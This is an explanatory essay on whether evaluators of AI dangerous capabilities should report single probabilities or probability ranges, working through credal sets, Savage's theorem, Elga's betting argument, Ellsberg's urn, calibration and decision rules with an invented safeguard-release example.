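# Reporting single probabilities or ranges in expert forecasts of AI capabilities

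## What a probability report says and what a range can mean

Forecasters and evaluators of AI systems often have to state how likely it is that a system has some ability, or will soon have it. A single-number report gives the probability as one value, such as 8%, while a probability range gives a lower and an upper value, such as 2% to 20%. Philosophers, statisticians and decision theorists disagree about which form suits a person with little evidence, a disagreement much older than AI. George Boole wrote in 1854 that it would be "unphilosophical" to suppose that the strength of an expectation can be measured by any numerical standard (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*, 2014). The choice matters in AI because companies and governments use test results to decide whether a model is safe to release.

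Suppose an evaluator has tested a new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and must report how likely it is that the model meets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer's policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. The evaluator could report "8%" or "2% to 20%". A reader can put the 8% straight into a calculation of costs, but can't tell whether it is based on months of testing or a single afternoon. The range shows that the evaluator is unsure, but not in what way, or whether 3% or 15% would be nearer the evaluator's own view. The same evaluator could give both reports without changing their mind, and neither need be mistaken.

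### The evaluation and the people who receive it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that it or its users could use to cause serious harm. The evaluators set the model tasks and study its answers. When possible, they use a version that does not refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. How much they can learn depends on the access the developer gives them and the time they have. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box access allows only questions and answers, grey-box access includes some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access includes all of them and the freedom to train the model further. The evaluation organisation Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with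 Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Short, shallow testing can produce false negatives, where evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and false positives, where they overrate the model. Evaluators can report a probability to acknowledge that either error may have occurred.

According to Charnock and colleagues, developers use evaluation results to decide on release and improve safeguards, governments use them to spot emerging risks, and regulators, customers and the public use them to judge companies' safety claims. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means in practice. Not every result reaches all of these audiences. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers' safety policies, quotes a policy under which the developer aims to inform the authorities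 once a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The policy lets the developer decide what information to give them and doesn't commit it to showing evaluation reports to the public. An evaluator may therefore be writing for readers who have quite different things to lose and who see only part of the results.

### Events, quantities and the intervals that go with them

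The statement "This model meets the threshold" describes an event and is either true or false. A pass rate on a set of tasks and the length of the longest task a model can finish are quantities. OpenAI's announcement of 1 September 2026, *Path to Astra*, concerned an event. OpenAI had earlier judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. After more evaluations, it stated that the model meets that level and that stronger safeguards must follow. The move from "might reach" to "meets" expresses a change of probability in words.

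Setting a cut-off turns a quantity into an event, as weather forecasters routinely do. For example, Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, start from the amount of rain that falls in 24 hours and ask whether it exceeds 5 millimetres. A forecast of the amount should be a distribution or an interval, while a forecast of whether it exceeds 5 millimetres should be a probability.

An interval for a quantity is a prediction interval, a range that should contain the value with a stated probability. Suppose an evaluator expects a model's pass rate on fresh tasks to follow a bell curve centred on 40%, with an 80% prediction interval from 22% to 58%. If the threshold were simply a pass rate of 60%, the probability of reaching it would be about 8%. The interval for the pass rate is wide and the probability of the event is still one number, and there is no conflict between them. (OpenAI's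 threshold is not a pass rate. It concerns finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so an evaluator who has a score still has some inferring to do.)

A prediction interval for a pass rate, such as "22% to 58%", is easy to mistake for a probability range because both are written in percentages. Once the evaluator runs the fresh tasks, the pass rate can be checked against the prediction interval, and over many such forecasts about eight in ten should fall inside. The probability range "2% to 20%" can't be checked this way because nobody observes the true probability. Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, points out that once people observe an uncertain event, its probability becomes one or zero, which rules out every value in between.

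### What people mean by "2% to 20%"

If no observation can show whether a range was right, the person who gives it has to say what it means. People use ranges to mean at least five different things.

- Sampling error in a frequency. A model that succeeds in 3 of 40 independent attempts has an observed success rate of 7.5%, and the usual exact 95% confidence interval for its long-run rate runs from about 2% to about 20%.
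- A distribution over an unknown frequency. The evaluator treats the long-run rate itself as uncertain, spreads belief over its possible values, and reports the stretch that holds most of that belief.
- Disagreement among experts. The most sceptical member of a panel said 2% and the most worried said 20%.
- Expected revision of one's own view. The evaluator would say 8% today and expects to say something between 2% and 20% after another month of testing.
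- A set of probabilities none of which the evidence favours. The evaluator regards every value from 2% to 20% as compatible with what is known, and sees no grounds for picking one.

Two ranges can have the same endpoints but mean different things. If a range reflects sampling error, more attempts at the same task will narrow it. More attempts may do little to narrow a range that reflects disagreement among panel members about what the task proves.

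A dialogue in *Ranges of Probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how two competent people can misunderstand each other's forecasts. Alice gives a candidate a 36.5% chance of winning an election, and Bob gives 30% to 43%. Alice objects that if Bob had to name a fair bet, he would have to use the mean of his range, which is her 36.5%. According to the post, Bob is forecasting how his probability will change as news arrives, while Alice is reporting her current probability. Bob misreads her 36.5% as a claim that her probability will hardly change.

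The post supports this with the example of an urn of red and blue balls. One observer has seen 6 red draws and 4 blue, another has seen 60 and 40, and the post says both give 60% for red on the next draw. (If they began by treating all mixtures as equally likely, the answers are 58.3% and 59.8%.) Their beliefs about the urn's actual mixture differ much more than their answers. The standard deviation is about 14 percentage points for the observer with ten draws and about 5 for the observer with a hundred. A range can convey this difference, which a single number can't do by itself. An evaluator can separately state a probability's resilience, which is how little it should move with further evidence.

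A range is often compatible with a definite number. In an example from Pearl, a coin comes from a gambler's basement, and you think it 80% likely to be fair, 10% likely to have a 60% chance of heads, and 10% likely to have a 40% chance of heads. "Between 40% and 60%" is a fair description of your doubts, yet your probability of heads on the next toss is exactly 50%. Pearl argues that, for a single bet on that toss, nobody could tell you apart from a person who believes the coin is fair. *Higher Order Probabilities* (2013) likewise describes an automatic procedure for combining probabilities of probabilities into one joint distribution, and warns that this step may lose information. For the evaluator, the lost information would include why the number was 8%.

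The last meaning on the list is the contentious one, because it denies that there is a definite number behind the range. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, sets out the intuition for it fairly before rejecting it. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag. How likely is it that the next object is toothpaste? There are no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to reason from. Any particular figure, such as 54% or 18%, seems made up, and a range such as 10% to 80% seems more honest. The bag troubles people because the evidence is both sparse and unspecific. Sparse evidence alone would not have this effect. You know almost nothing about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but 50% is plainly the answer.

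One motive for giving a range, according to a commenter on *Ranges of Probabilities*, is having "no reason to favor one precise probability over various others in the range". On this view, being forced to bet does not justify a single probability, because choosing a value under pressure gives you no reason to favor it.

An evaluator may also hold a definite degree of belief but be unable to identify it exactly by introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from belief that is itself indeterminate or unspecific, and credits the philosopher Isaac Levi with insisting on the difference. The distinction matters when collecting forecasts because better questions may help an evaluator find a number they already have in mind, but will only lead them to invent one if no such number exists.

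### Credences, credal sets and expected loss

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. On the standard view, a rational person's credences form a probability function p, which assigns 0 to what is impossible and 1 to what is certain. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. An evaluator with a credence of 0.08 that the model meets the threshold should therefore have a credence of 0.92 that it does not.

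Imprecise probability is the family of theories that drop the demand for a single function. In its best-known form a person's belief state is a credal set P, which contains many probability functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers the picture of a committee, each member of which has precise opinions, while the committee as a whole stands for one believer. The lower probability of a proposition X is then the smallest value that the members give it, and the upper probability is the largest (for infinite sets, the greatest lower bound and the least upper bound):

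lower P(X) = inf { p(X) : p in P }

upper P(X) = sup { p(X) : p in P }

The member that gives X its highest probability also gives not-X its lowest, so upper P(X) = 1 − lower P(not X). If the probability that the model meets the threshold ranges from 2% to 20%, the probability that it does not ranges from 80% to 98%.

A probability range gives only the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set, so different sets can have the same range. A committee of two people, one at 2% and one at 20%, has the same range as a committee that also has a member at every value in between. Separate ranges also omit how the probabilities of different propositions are related. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix, blue has the range 0 to 2/3 and so does yellow. Every member of the set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, but nobody could work that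 out from the two ranges alone.

The expected loss of an action is the average of its possible losses, each weighted by the probability of the state in which it occurs. A single probability function gives each action one expected loss, but a credal set gives it one for each probability function in the set, so choosing between actions takes a further rule.

### An invented example

In this made-up case, with figures chosen for easy arithmetic, a developer must decide whether to add stronger safeguards to a model before release. Adding them prevents all the harm but means a loss of 1 unit whether or not the model meets the capability threshold. Leaving them out means a loss of 20 units if the model meets the threshold and no loss if it does not.

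If p is the probability that the model meets the threshold, adding the safeguards has an expected loss of 1 and omitting them has an expected loss of 20p. The break-even probability is therefore 5%, and adding the safeguards has the lower expected loss only above it. Palmer and Richardson give the same rule for weather warnings, where a precaution that costs C and prevents a loss L is worth taking when the probability exceeds C/L. The ratio depends on who is deciding. In their illustration C/L is 0.1, and a reader with that ratio would not take the precaution at a probability of 8%.

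The evaluator in the example is in two minds about the tests. If they brought out nearly all of the model's ability, the probability that it meets the threshold is 2%. If they missed a good part of it, the probability is 20%. The evaluator gives the 2% case a weight of two thirds and the 20% case a weight of one third, and the average is

(2/3 × 2%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 8%.

| Probability that the model meets the threshold | Expected loss with safeguards | Expected loss without | Cheaper choice |
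|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.4 | omit them |
| 8% (the weighted average) | 1 | 1.6 | add them |
| 20% | 1 | 4 | add them |

The break-even probability lies inside the range, so the end points support opposite actions. The average, 8%, supports safeguards, and it is enough to make this choice because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability. But the evaluator needs the weights to calculate the average. An evaluator who thought 2% and 20% were both defensible, and had no grounds for weighting one against the other, would have a credal set with two members and no average to report.

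## When one number is enough for a decision

The developer in the invented example could act on 8% alone, even though the evaluator had two values in mind. The reason is a short piece of algebra that covers every choice turning on a single event. Suppose an action brings a loss of L1 if the event happens and L0 if it doesn't. At probability p its expected loss is

pL1 + (1 − p)L0 = L0 + p(L1 − L0)

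which is a straight line in p. An evaluator who is unsure of p, but can put weights on its possible values, finds the expected loss by averaging points on that line. The average of those points is also on the line, at the average value of p. Writing E for a weighted average,

E[L0 + p(L1 − L0)] = L0 + E[p](L1 − L0)

The expected loss depends on the mean of p but not on its spread. Without safeguards, the evaluator's two cases have expected losses of 0.4 and 4, with a weighted average of 1.6. An evaluator who was certain that p is 8%, the weighted mean of the two cases, would also get 1.6. So would one who thought p was either 0 or 1, with an 8% chance of its being 1. All of them would add safeguards, because 1.6 is more than the loss of 1 from adding them.

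### Probabilities of probabilities

The evaluator's weights are second-order probabilities, or probabilities of probabilities. *Higher Order Probabilities* gives the general principle that an event's first-order probability must equal the expectation of the second-order one. *The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) explains that second-order probabilities add no new kind of uncertainty because they are conditional expectations that follow from the original probability model. In the example, the 2% and the 20% are conditional on how well the tests worked, and the weight of one third is the ordinary probability that the tests fell short. Pearl concludes that probabilities of probabilities contribute nothing to representing uncertainty. He is right that they need no separate theory, but averaging the 2% and the 20% still discards the reasons behind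 the 8%.

*Interval-Based Decisions for Reasoning Systems* (2013) asks why an evaluator who is unsure of the probability should be sure of the weights used in this averaging. A small error in a weight can change a decision just as a small error in a probability can. If w is the weight on the 20% case, the average is 2% + 18w percentage points, and it crosses the 5% break-even probability when w is one sixth. An evaluator who could defend any weight from 10% to 50% gets averages from 3.8% to 11%, which is again a range that includes the break-even probability. Putting weights on the weights raises the same question about the new weights.

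Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, raises a problem for defenders of ranges who refuse to weight the probabilities within them. If thin evidence can't justify one exact number, it is hard to see how it can justify exact endpoints, such as 20% to 80% rather than 20% to 80.001%. The natural fix is to give less weight to values near the endpoints. But the weights can then be used to average the probabilities into a single number, so the range is no longer needed. Carr interprets the weights as the person's ordinary credences about which probabilities the evidence supports. She accepts that defenders of ranges may have other solutions.

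The algebra shows that a person who assigns weights to the probabilities in a range needs only their weighted mean for a one-off choice, but it doesn't establish that a rational person must assign such weights.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage offered a reason in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He began with a person's preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and he assumed no probabilities. He required that the person can rank any two acts and that the rankings never run in a circle. States in which two acts have the same outcome must not affect which act the person prefers (the "sure-thing principle"), and changing the size of the prize must not change which of two events the person would rather bet on. Further conditions ensure that the person can compare events finely enough to yield exact probabilities.

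Savage proved that anyone who meets his conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function. Carr notes that in theorems of this type, the probability function is unique and the utility scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

An evaluator's preferences between bets can yield a number. Suppose an evaluator can win the same prize by betting either that the model meets the threshold or that a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If they bet on the model when 7 balls are red and on the urn when 9 are, their probability that the model meets the threshold is between 7% and 9%. An urn with more balls would narrow that range.

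An evaluator whose belief is "2% to 20%" would not behave like this. They would bet on the model over an urn with 1 red ball, and on an urn with 25 red balls over the model, but with 10 red balls they might have no preference. If they thought the two bets equally good, adding a dollar to one prize would make them prefer it, but here it might not. Savage's first condition excludes such people because it requires them to be able to rank any two bets. The theorem therefore shows what follows from being able to rank everything, and a defender of ranges can deny that rationality requires this ability.

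Carr considers a defender who concedes still more. Suppose rational people must always act as though they had one probability. On a common view of belief, a person's credences are whatever best explains and makes sense of their choices, and then a credal set would be a pointless complication. The defender can reject that view and keep the set as a record of how unclear the evidence is, even if it never affects a choice. Carr thinks this would be worth accepting only if there were good reason to believe that unclear evidence demands imprecise credences. (Arguments from how forecasts are scored also favour single numbers, but they appeal to accuracy instead of choice.)

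### Elga's two bets

Elga tries to show that a person who doesn't assign a single probability to a proposition can pass up a certain gain. A bookmaker offers two bets, one right after the other, on a proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Worth taking alone if the probability of H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 60% |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 40% |
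| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | anything |

The person knows from the start that both bets will be offered, learns nothing between the offers and cares only about money. Mahtani (2016) works through the arithmetic in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If the person gives H a probability of x, bet A has an expected gain of 15 − 25x, which is positive when x is below 60%, and bet B has an expected gain of 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 40%. Every x meets at least one of these conditions, so a person with a single probability always takes at least one of the bets.

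If the person has a range from 10% to 80%, the expected gain runs from −$5 to $12.50 for bet A and from −$7.50 to $10 for bet B. A permissive rule for credal sets allows any action that is best under at least one probability function in the set. It allows the person to refuse A, because A has an expected loss at 80%, and then to refuse B, because B has an expected loss at 10%. The person then gains nothing, although accepting both bets would have guaranteed $5.

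Elga points out that a suitable pair of bets exists for any range. For the evaluator whose range is 2% to 20%, one bet could lose 90 units if the model meets the threshold and win 10 if it doesn't, while the other could win 92 if the model meets the threshold and lose 8 if it doesn't. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of 2 units. Their break-even probabilities are 10% and 8%, both inside the range, so the permissive rule lets the evaluator refuse both.

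The argument assumes that no perfectly rational person would refuse both bets. Elga admits that he has no further argument for this and asks readers to imagine someone doing it. Isaac Levi, who developed one of the permissive rules, accepted that a rational person could refuse both, since he saw no obligation to use the same probability function in both choices. Mahtani, who takes no final side on ranges, agrees with Elga that refusing both would be stupid. Most of those who replied to Elga accept the assumption and look for a rule that keeps the range but secures the $5.

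### Ways to keep the range and the five dollars

The simplest rule is to bet according to the midpoint of the range, which here is 45%. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. Someone who thinks the evidence supports no exact probability should find it just as odd that it supports an exact price of $45 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. He later credited the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that the midpoint rule has a worse problem than he had claimed, because a person who follows it may bet in ways that no one with precise probabilities would. For example, suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and the credal set has three members, each giving a different candidate 80% and the other two 10% each. Every candidate then has a range of 10% to 80% and a midpoint of 45%, so the midpoints add up to 135% rather than 100%.

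Under another proposal, a person's earlier choices narrow the range. Refusing bet A would narrow it to 60–80%, and bet B would then clearly be worth taking. Elga replies that this changes a person's opinion without new evidence. If a rain poncho and a suede jacket were both reasonable choices this morning, putting on the poncho shouldn't make you confident that it will rain.

A person could instead plan over the whole sequence. At the outset there are four complete plans, and "refuse both" is worse than "take both" at every probability in the range, so even the permissive rule excludes it. The person might choose "refuse A, then take B" and stick to it. A related proposal treats each refusal as reasonable in itself but the pair as irrational. Elga objects to both proposals by comparing a Sally who has refused A and is now considering B with a Sally who was only ever offered B. Both have the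 same beliefs about rain and stand to win or lose the same sums from here on. Since Sally cares only about money, Elga argues, rationality can't require her to take B in one case and allow her to refuse it in the other. Philosophers who defend "resolute choice" disagree, because people who keep to their plans often do better by their own standards. Elga acknowledges this literature but doesn't try to settle the dispute.

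The reply that did most damage to Elga's original argument requires no commitment, only foresight. Under the maximin rule, a person picks the action whose lowest expected gain across the credal set is highest. Offered alone, both bets fail, since their lowest expected gains are −$5 and −$7.50. But a maximin reasoner who knows that B is coming can work backwards:

- After taking A, taking B guarantees $5, while refusing B leaves a lowest expected gain of −$5. They would take B.
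- After refusing A, taking B has a lowest expected gain of −$7.50, while refusing it gives 0. They would refuse B.

So the first choice is really between $5 and nothing, and they take both bets. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, attributes the problem to Elga valuing bet A without accounting for what the person will do about bet B. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can choose reasonably over a sequence of bets. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his criticism but objects that it sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

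Mahtani thinks the concession is unnecessary. Someone offered a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day will buy it at 1 cent and refuse it at 99 cents, but at 45 cents they waver and decide on a whim. She takes this instability to be the mark of an imprecise probability. If she is right, a person with a range can't predict what they will do about bet B, so the backward reasoning can't start. Her objection applies to people as they usually are, and has less force against an organisation that follows a written decision rule. She does not reject the planning and sequence proposals, provided their defenders can answer Elga's point about Sally.

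Elga's argument succeeds against people who hold a range and apply the most permissive decision rule to each choice separately. Chandler weakens Elga's principle slightly and finds that at least one rule for credal sets satisfies the weaker version, while the most permissive rules still violate it. Elga's argument shows that a range needs a decision rule and that the available rules have drawbacks a person with a single probability avoids, but it doesn't show that every range is irrational.

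### When acting on the numbers pays

Savage and Elga are concerned with consistency, but a consistent evaluator can still be badly wrong. Someone who gives every model an 8% chance of meeting the threshold, when half of them do, will bet consistently but give developers terrible advice. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) calls predictions calibrated if their probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. It proves that if predictions are calibrated within every group of cases with the same stakes, total expected utility equals total utility received. When this holds for two policies, the one with the higher expected total brings more utility.

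Calibration over all cases together would not be enough. Suppose an evaluator gives each of twenty models a 10% chance of meeting the threshold, and two of them meet it, as predicted. Ten of the models would each cause a loss of 20 units if they met the threshold, and the other ten would each cause a loss of 200, so the predicted total loss is 220. If both models that meet the threshold are in the second group, the actual loss is 400.

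When forecasts are calibrated, the expected losses in the running example match the actual average losses. Of 100 models rated at 8%, eight meet the threshold. Releasing all 100 without safeguards leads to a total loss of 160 units, or 1.6 per model, while safeguarding them all leads to a loss of 100 units, or 1 per model.

Höltgen doubts that anyone can assume this for a few high-stakes decisions, and his example is choosing a treatment for breast cancer. A good record gives some reason to trust the next forecast, but a short one gives little. He derives a limit on how often a poor forecasting method will look good by luck, assuming that past cases are an unbiased sample. A method whose probabilities are on average 20 percentage points too high would appear to be off by 5 points or less in at most about 10% of samples of 200 forecasts, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500. With only 20 forecasts,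 the same formula gives a limit of about 80%.

He suggests that caution may be sensible in such cases, and he offers a weaker standard for probability ranges, which requires the number of events to fall between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper ones. A hundred reports of "2% to 20%" meet this standard if between 2 and 20 of the models reach the threshold, which would mean a loss of 40 to 400 units without safeguards. The standard is easy to meet, since a forecaster who always answers "0% to 100%" can never fail it.

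### What further testing is worth

Höltgen also points out that a calibrated forecaster can still be of little help. Someone who always gives the long-run average is calibrated, but users could tailor their decisions better if the forecasts distinguished between cases. Suppose 300 models all look like the one in the example. In 200 of them, the tests brought out nearly all of the ability, and 4 of these (2%) meet the threshold. In the other 100, the tests missed a good part of the ability, and 20 meet the threshold. A forecast of 8% for all 300 is perfectly calibrated, and a developer who acts on it safeguards every model at a cost of 300 units. A developer who knew which group each model was in would safeguard only the second group. That costs 100 units, plus 80 for the four unsafeguarded models that meet the threshold, for a total of 180.

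The saving is 0.4 units per model, and the evaluator can work it out in advance for a single model. If further testing would reveal which value is right, there is a two-thirds chance that the answer is 2%, and the developer would leave the safeguards out at an expected loss of 0.4. There is a one-third chance that it is 20%, and the developer would add them at a loss of 1. The expected loss is

(2/3 × 0.4) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.6

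compared with 1 for deciding now. The developer should be willing to pay up to 0.4 units for the testing, including the cost of any delay.

A less reliable test is worth less. Suppose it identifies the right case 80% of the time. A reassuring result, which has a 60% chance, lowers the probability from 8% to 4%, and a worrying one raises it to 14%. The developer would omit the safeguards after the first result and add them after the second, for an expected loss of (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 1) = 0.88, so the test is worth 0.12.

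Another evaluator's 8% might be more resilient, meaning they would still say 8% whatever the extra testing revealed about the earlier tests. The testing then couldn't change the developer's decision, so it would be worth nothing. Both forecasts support the same decision today, but only the less resilient one gives the developer a reason to wait for the testing.

A spread between possible values doesn't by itself make testing valuable. If the evaluator's two values were 6% and 12%, again with weights of two thirds and one third, the mean would still be 8%. Both values are above the 5% break-even probability, so the developer would add safeguards either way and gain nothing by finding out which was right.

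### Two systems with the same unknown

The mean also falls short when a decision depends on more than one event. Suppose the evaluator used the same tests on two similar models, so that the tests either worked well on both or missed a good part of the ability in both. Each model has an 8% probability of meeting the threshold. A reader who had only those two numbers, and who treated the models as independent, would multiply them and get 0.64% for the probability that both meet it. The correct calculation takes each case separately, assuming that within each case the models are independent:

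(2/3 × 0.02²) + (1/3 × 0.20²) = 0.0136, or 1.36%.

This is more than twice as high because the average of p² equals the square of the mean plus the variance of p, which here is 0.0064 + 0.0072. So the spread matters for the two models together, although it didn't affect the single decision. It also means that if the first model turns out to meet the threshold, the probability for the second rises from 8% to 17%, because that result makes it more likely that the tests fell short.

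The difference can reverse a choice. Suppose serious harm, with a loss of 100 units, occurs only if both models meet the threshold, and a precaution would prevent it at a loss of 1 unit. Without the precaution, the expected loss is 0.64 units at a probability of 0.64% and 1.36 units at 1.36%, so the precaution is worth taking only at the higher probability.

None of these calculations required a probability range. "Both models meet the threshold" is an event with a single probability, and expected loss is linear in that probability too. By the expected-loss argument, an evaluator who has assigned weights to the possibilities should therefore report a single probability for one event and one decision. Recipients who face different losses can each compare the 8% with their own break-even probability. A recipient who may order more tests, or who is responsible for several models, needs more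 numbers. The evaluator could report 8% overall, 2% if the tests brought out nearly all of the model's ability, 20% if they missed a good part of it, and a one-third chance that they missed a good part. The evaluator could add that the same doubt applies to the second model.

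## When the evidence supports no single number

An evaluator who can't defend any weights for 2% and 20% has no average to report. Defenders of imprecise probability think this evaluator has made no mistake, and some think it would be a mistake to give an exact figure on the same evidence. Their best-known example is a bet on an urn.

### Ellsberg's urn

The earlier urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. You bet on a colour, draw one marble, and win a prize if the marble is that colour.

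| Bet | Red drawn | Blue drawn | Yellow drawn | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | win | – | – | 1/3 |
| Blue | – | win | – | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | win | – | win | 1/3 to 1 |
| Blue or yellow | – | win | win | 2/3 |

Many people choose to bet on red rather than blue. Many of the same people choose "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", because both times they take the bet whose odds they know.

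No single probability function fits both choices. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of red, blue and yellow. A person who maximises expected winnings prefers red to blue only if r > b, and prefers "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" only if b + y > r + y, which means b > r. The choices also violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If the marble is yellow, the bets on red and on blue both lose and the other two bets both win, so yellow should not affect how a person ranks red against blue.

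Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, called this behaviour "deliberate and orderly". When he put such choices to leading decision theorists, some, including Savage, broke the axioms and stood by their choices. Ellsberg thought many people facing very unclear odds act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates, without expecting the worst. An evaluator who reasoned like this might estimate an 8% chance of a bad outcome but act as if it were 12%.

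A credal set can represent the beliefs of the person at the urn, because its probability distributions all give red the same probability but give blue different ones. Someone who dislikes unknown odds can then make both of the usual choices without contradicting themselves.

The choices are common, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which they were rarer than most discussions assume. It also reports a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein. In ordinary life, a stranger who offers a bet on an unknown mix may know something about the mix, and people may bring their suspicion of such bets to the urn. Someone with a single probability function can be suspicious too, so the choices don't necessarily show imprecise beliefs. A regulator reading a developer's own test results has a similar reason for caution, and could express it by raising a single number.

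### Unable to be exact, or right not to be

People may lack an exact probability because their minds are limited or because the evidence doesn't support one. Carr notes that for people there is typically no real psychological difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001. That is a reason to think people can't be exact, but it leaves open whether they should be, since the evidence might still support an exact number that a better mind could find. In a 1974 passage that Carr quotes, Levi wrote that even if people had roughly the abilities that the standard theory assumes, there are many situations in which they "ought not to have" precise probability judgments.

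The urn example helps separate the two claims. Steele, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, points out that if people had an exact probability and merely failed to identify it, some probability function would still make their choices the best ones. No probability function does this for the choices people usually make about the urn. The philosopher Mark Kaplan also objects that, while exact probabilities suit a coin of known bias, they are the wrong ideal when evidence is poor, no matter how good the thinker.

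An evaluator who gives a range could ask whether another month of thinking about the same test results would narrow it to a single number. If it would, the range reflects unfinished analysis. Levi's claim is about an evaluator who has finished thinking and still has no grounds for choosing one number over another.

### Why thin evidence might rule out an exact number

Levi, as quoted by Elga, argued that a definite numerical judgment would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" on some evidence. The statistician Peter Walley held that when there is little evidence, beliefs should be indeterminate "to reflect the lack of information". He thought that no reasoning, however clever, could identify a most probable hypothesis from almost no information.

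Carr sets out an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. A factory makes coins of every possible bias, and you have one but don't know its bias. If you treat all biases as equally likely, your probability of heads on the next toss is 50%. The same assumption makes every number of heads from 0 to 100 equally likely in the next hundred tosses. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is therefore 17/101, or about 16.8%, slightly more than the 16.7% chance that a fair die lands on one. You should then prefer betting $100 on fewer than 17 heads to betting it on the die landing on one. Joyce doubts that someone who knows nothing about the coin has evidence for so fine a comparison.

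Carr agrees that you may have no idea whether your evidence justifies the comparison, but thinks you can still hold the credence while being unsure whether it is right. This answers the charge of false certainty but doesn't explain why you should have started from equal weights.

Equal weights also depend on the choice of scale, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia credits to Chandler. Suppose an evaluator knows only that a model needs between 1 and 4 hours for a task. If they spread their belief evenly over the hours, the probability that the model finishes within 2 hours is 1/3. If they spread it evenly over speeds, from a quarter of a task per hour to one task per hour, the probability is 2/3. Time and speed describe the same fact, and the evaluator has no reason to prefer one scale. Using the set of all probability functions treats both scales alike, but then the probability of finishing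 within 2 hours can be anything from 0% to 100%.

Exact probabilities can still combine into a range. Suppose an evaluator gives each of two models an 8% probability of meeting the threshold and knows nothing about how the two are related. The probability that both meet it could be anywhere from 0%, if at most one of them can meet it, to 8%, if either both meet it or neither does. That range includes 1%, the probability above which a precaution against both models meeting the threshold was worth taking in the last section's example. To give a single number, the evaluator would have to assume, without evidence, that the models are related in a particular way or that they are independent.

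A range also lets a person suspend judgement about a bet. If a ticket pays $100 when the model meets the threshold, an evaluator at 8% should buy it below $8 and sell it above $8. An evaluator at 2% to 20% would buy below $2 and sell above $20, and may refuse to do either in between. One measure of how much the evidence leaves undecided is 1 minus the sum of the lower probability of the event and the lower probability of its opposite, which is 1 − (0.02 + 0.80) = 0.18 here and always zero for a single number.

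The Stanford Encyclopedia warns against reading that 0.18 as a measure of how little evidence there is. If two equally reliable witnesses contradict each other about a coin's bias, you have more evidence than before they spoke, and that evidence may be why your range is wide.

### Three rules for choosing with a range

A developer who receives "2% to 20%" without weights still has to decide about the safeguards. Three rules are prominent.

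- Best worst case, or Gamma-maximin. This is the maximin rule from Elga's bets, stated for losses: choose the action whose highest expected loss is lowest. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe this as perhaps the most commonly used rule.
- Smallest maximum regret. An action's regret at a given probability is its expected loss minus that of the best action at that probability. Choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.
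- E-admissibility, Levi's rule. This is the permissive rule from Elga's bets, which allows any action that at least one probability in the set favours.

The table applies them to the running example, in which leaving out the safeguards has an expected loss of 20p. The safeguards cost either 1 unit, as before, or 3 units.

| | Add, cost 1 | Omit, cost 1 | Add, cost 3 | Omit, cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
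| Expected loss at 2% | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Expected loss at 20% | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Worst expected loss | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Regret at 2% | 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Regret at 20% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Largest regret | 0.6 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |

If safeguards cost 1, the worst-case rule favours adding them because the highest expected loss is 1 with them and 4 without them. The regret rule also favours adding them, because the maximum regret is 0.6 with them and 3 without them. Levi's rule allows either action, since omitting safeguards is better at a probability of 2% and adding them is better at 20%.

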